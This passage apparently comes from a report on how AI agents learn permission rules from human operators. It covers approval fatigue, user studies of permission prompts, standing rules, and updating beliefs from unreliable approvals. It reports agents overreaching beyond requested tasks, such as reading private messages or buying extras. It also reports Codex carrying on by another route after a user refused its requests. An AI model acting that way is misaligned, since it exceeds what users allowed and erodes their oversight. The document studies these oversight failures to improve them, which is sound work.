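Suppose the operator means C, but the remark about customer names leads the agent to test F, which forbids any company file from leaving. TRACE would generate actions that obey F and show them to the operator. All of them also obey C, so the operator has no reason to object unless the task needs a file to go out. If the operator doesn't object, TRACE adopts F. The faster bound doesn't apply either, because it requires every wrong candidate to be incompatible with the true requirements, as the 1980s are with the 1990s. F is stricter than C but compatible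 with it.

An agent that learns prohibitions from reasons therefore needs a second kind of test before it adopts F. It should pick an action that F would block and C would allow, such as mailing a brochure, and ask the operator whether it may take that action.

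## How people answer permission questions

The methods for choosing questions assume that the operator answers correctly and would give the same answer next week. One wrong answer can badly mislead a learner that relies on this assumption. Suppose the office operator means C, and the agent asks whether it may export customer data by a new route. If the operator clicks "allow" without reading, the agent eliminates C, D, F and O, because all four forbid that export. Only L remains, which lets the agent leak customer data by any route except the original three.

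### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of what the agent proposes may be fine. If 7% of proposals deserve refusal, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will accept 93%, and so will a user who reads nothing and refuses 7% at random. The second user, however, will accept 93% of the harmful proposals. If only 1% deserve refusal, users who accept 93% must be refusing many harmless actions.

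*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators track how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent, plant known errors among the agent's proposals, and count how many the reviewer catches. Disagreement may fall because the reviewer has stopped looking or because the agent has improved, and only the planted errors can show which. The operator needs to plant more than a few, since a reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could still plausibly be missing a quarter of the real ones.

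Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys.

Even a careful reader can't judge a permission prompt that leaves out what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever the script does, which the prompt doesn't show.

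If attention runs out, asking more questions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to some number of questions and then tires:

reliability at question n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action let through 57%. If the agent asked about all 210 proposals in the office's week in random order, this reviewer would catch, on average, fewer than four of the 10 exports. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

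### Three ways of supervising the same day

In August 2026, Yan compared three permission designs using 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for.

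One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first, letting eight through and passing the other ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four broad categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information).

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
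|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review, after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the gaps were slightly wider among the 94 participants from the randomised stage. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs.

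When setting rules, participants mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. The pattern was clearest for private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing else.

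The automated reviewer had passed all seven overreach actions to the participants. Every one that went ahead in that group was therefore also a human decision. This table shows how often people approved each action when a prompt appeared:

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
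| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter. This might make the rest look more permissive than the whole group, but it explains only part of the difference. If we include the rules' automatic decisions, private messages were still read for 19 of 35 participants (54%), against 35% in the group that had to approve every action. Prompt fatigue doesn't explain the difference either, since people with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than that group. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan's study can't show why they approved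 more.

People don't always want to forbid overreach. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, although nobody had asked it to. Some of the other approvals may also have been sincere, particularly because no real money or messages were involved.

The breadth of the categories may also have discouraged people from choosing "allow" or "never". Yan suggests that more specific rules, such as ones about a particular recipient or amount, might be easier to decide on in advance.

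### What two examples per category predicted

Before the day began, every participant judged two examples in each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra that nobody had requested. Yan didn't give these answers to any learner or use them to set up any of the designs, so the study didn't test how well a system would have done if it had inferred a rule from the two answers in each category.

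The study does give some idea of how hard it would be to learn standing rules from individual answers. The standing-rules group gave 140 pairs of answers, one for each participant and category. In 66 pairs the two answers differed, often for good reason, because in three categories one example was part of a requested task and the other wasn't. In 52 pairs, both answers were "ask me first". In the remaining 22, the participant answered "never" twice or "automatic" twice, but chose the matching standing rule in only 11. If a system had turned those matching answers into standing rules, its rule would have differed from the participant's own choice half of the time.

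The earlier answers weren't a reliable guide to later decisions either. Participants in this group were asked at run time about 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had marked "never", and they approved 24 of them. Someone could reasonably give both answers, because the questions were different. The example was about whether the assistant should read private messages "on its own", while the prompt was a request for permission to do it now.

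### When the same person answers differently

A cleaner test is to ask someone exactly the same question more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with choices between two patients who needed a transplant, in up to ten sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six such choices across sessions and twice within each session, with 1,227 participants. Participants answered more consistently in the uncontroversial cases than in the others.

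If permission decisions work the same way, the operator may be least sure about borderline actions, which are the ones an agent will tend to ask about when it looks for informative questions.

Consistency also depends on the subject. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of people either shared everything or withheld everything when the request concerned entertainment or a smart home. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. One answer is therefore a fairly good guide to the next for a music app, but not for a bank account. People in the same company may also disagree, so an agent that asks whoever is on duty could receive answers that follow two or three different rules.

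Some of what looks like noise comes from circumstances the agent hasn't recorded. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 67.3% were less willing when the request didn't fit the task. About 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of what the agent produced. If the office agent stores only the action and the answer, it can't tell a rushed approval from a considered one.

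Refusals are ambiguous too. After another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new way respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. The office operator could rule out L by refusing the whole approach, but the three blocked exports can't rule it out.

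### Turning one answer into a rule

Since version 6.0, Android has asked the user when an app first requests a sensitive permission and has applied the answer to that app's later requests for the same permission. According to *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), this produced a median of 6.6% privacy violations, where the phone allowed something the user wanted to deny, and 5.0% losses of functionality, where the phone denied something the user wanted to allow. Those rates are tolerable for many purposes, but each answer applies to only one app and one permission.

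Agents meet new situations more often, so their designers are tempted to apply one answer to more of them. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three synthetic responders, programs that stand in for users. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's description of the results, a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one.

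Brigham and colleagues found that user input can make an agent considerably safer and that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, but no assistant was best in every setting. Because the responders were synthetic, the tests can't show how often real people would accept a proposed rule that was too broad.

A rule based on a hasty answer does less harm if the user can revoke it. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others update their policies from the user's decisions at run time and offer no way to prevent or reverse the update. Commercial agents generally do better, with exceptions. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner could find no way to withdraw a session's folder permission from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent.

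### Learning from unreliable answers

An agent can allow for mistakes by treating an answer as evidence and not as proof. Let p be the probability that the operator's rule forbids an action, m the chance that the operator approves an action the rule forbids, and f the chance that the operator refuses one it allows. After an approval,

P(forbidden | approved) = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

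For example, the people in Yan's study who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and refused 5.9% of the required ones. The first figure probably overstates their errors, since some of them may have wanted the extra actions.

The office agent starts by assuming an 89% chance that the operator forbids a new route for customer data. One approval lowers this only to 78%, while one refusal raises it to 99%. Approvals are weaker evidence because people with these error rates often approve things they would rather forbid. Three independent approvals lower the chance to 39%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false block, the agent needs six approvals before allowing the route without asking is its best choice.

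But six clicks in one afternoon are not independent, because a tired operator is still tired at the next prompt, and someone who misunderstood the command will misunderstand it again. The agent should repeat the question at another time and in different words, and only for actions where a mistake would be serious, because every repetition uses up the operator's attention.

Getting a better answer the first time may take less effort than asking again. Instead of showing the tool call, the prompt could explain that anyone with the link will be able to read 3,000 customers' names and addresses, and whether anyone can undo that. If this reduced the share of forbidden actions that the operator approves from 40.3% to 10%, a single approval would lower the chance that the action is forbidden from 89% to 46%, a larger drop than two careless approvals would produce. These studies did not measure how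 much a clearer prompt helps. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, and people still approved a good deal of overreach.

The agent should also keep permission for one action separate from what it concludes about the rule. If the operator approves sending a customer list to the company's auditor, the agent can send it, but the operator may still mean C and be making an exception. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that even repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. The agent could then send later lists to the auditor without asking, but would still have to ask before sending one to anybody else.
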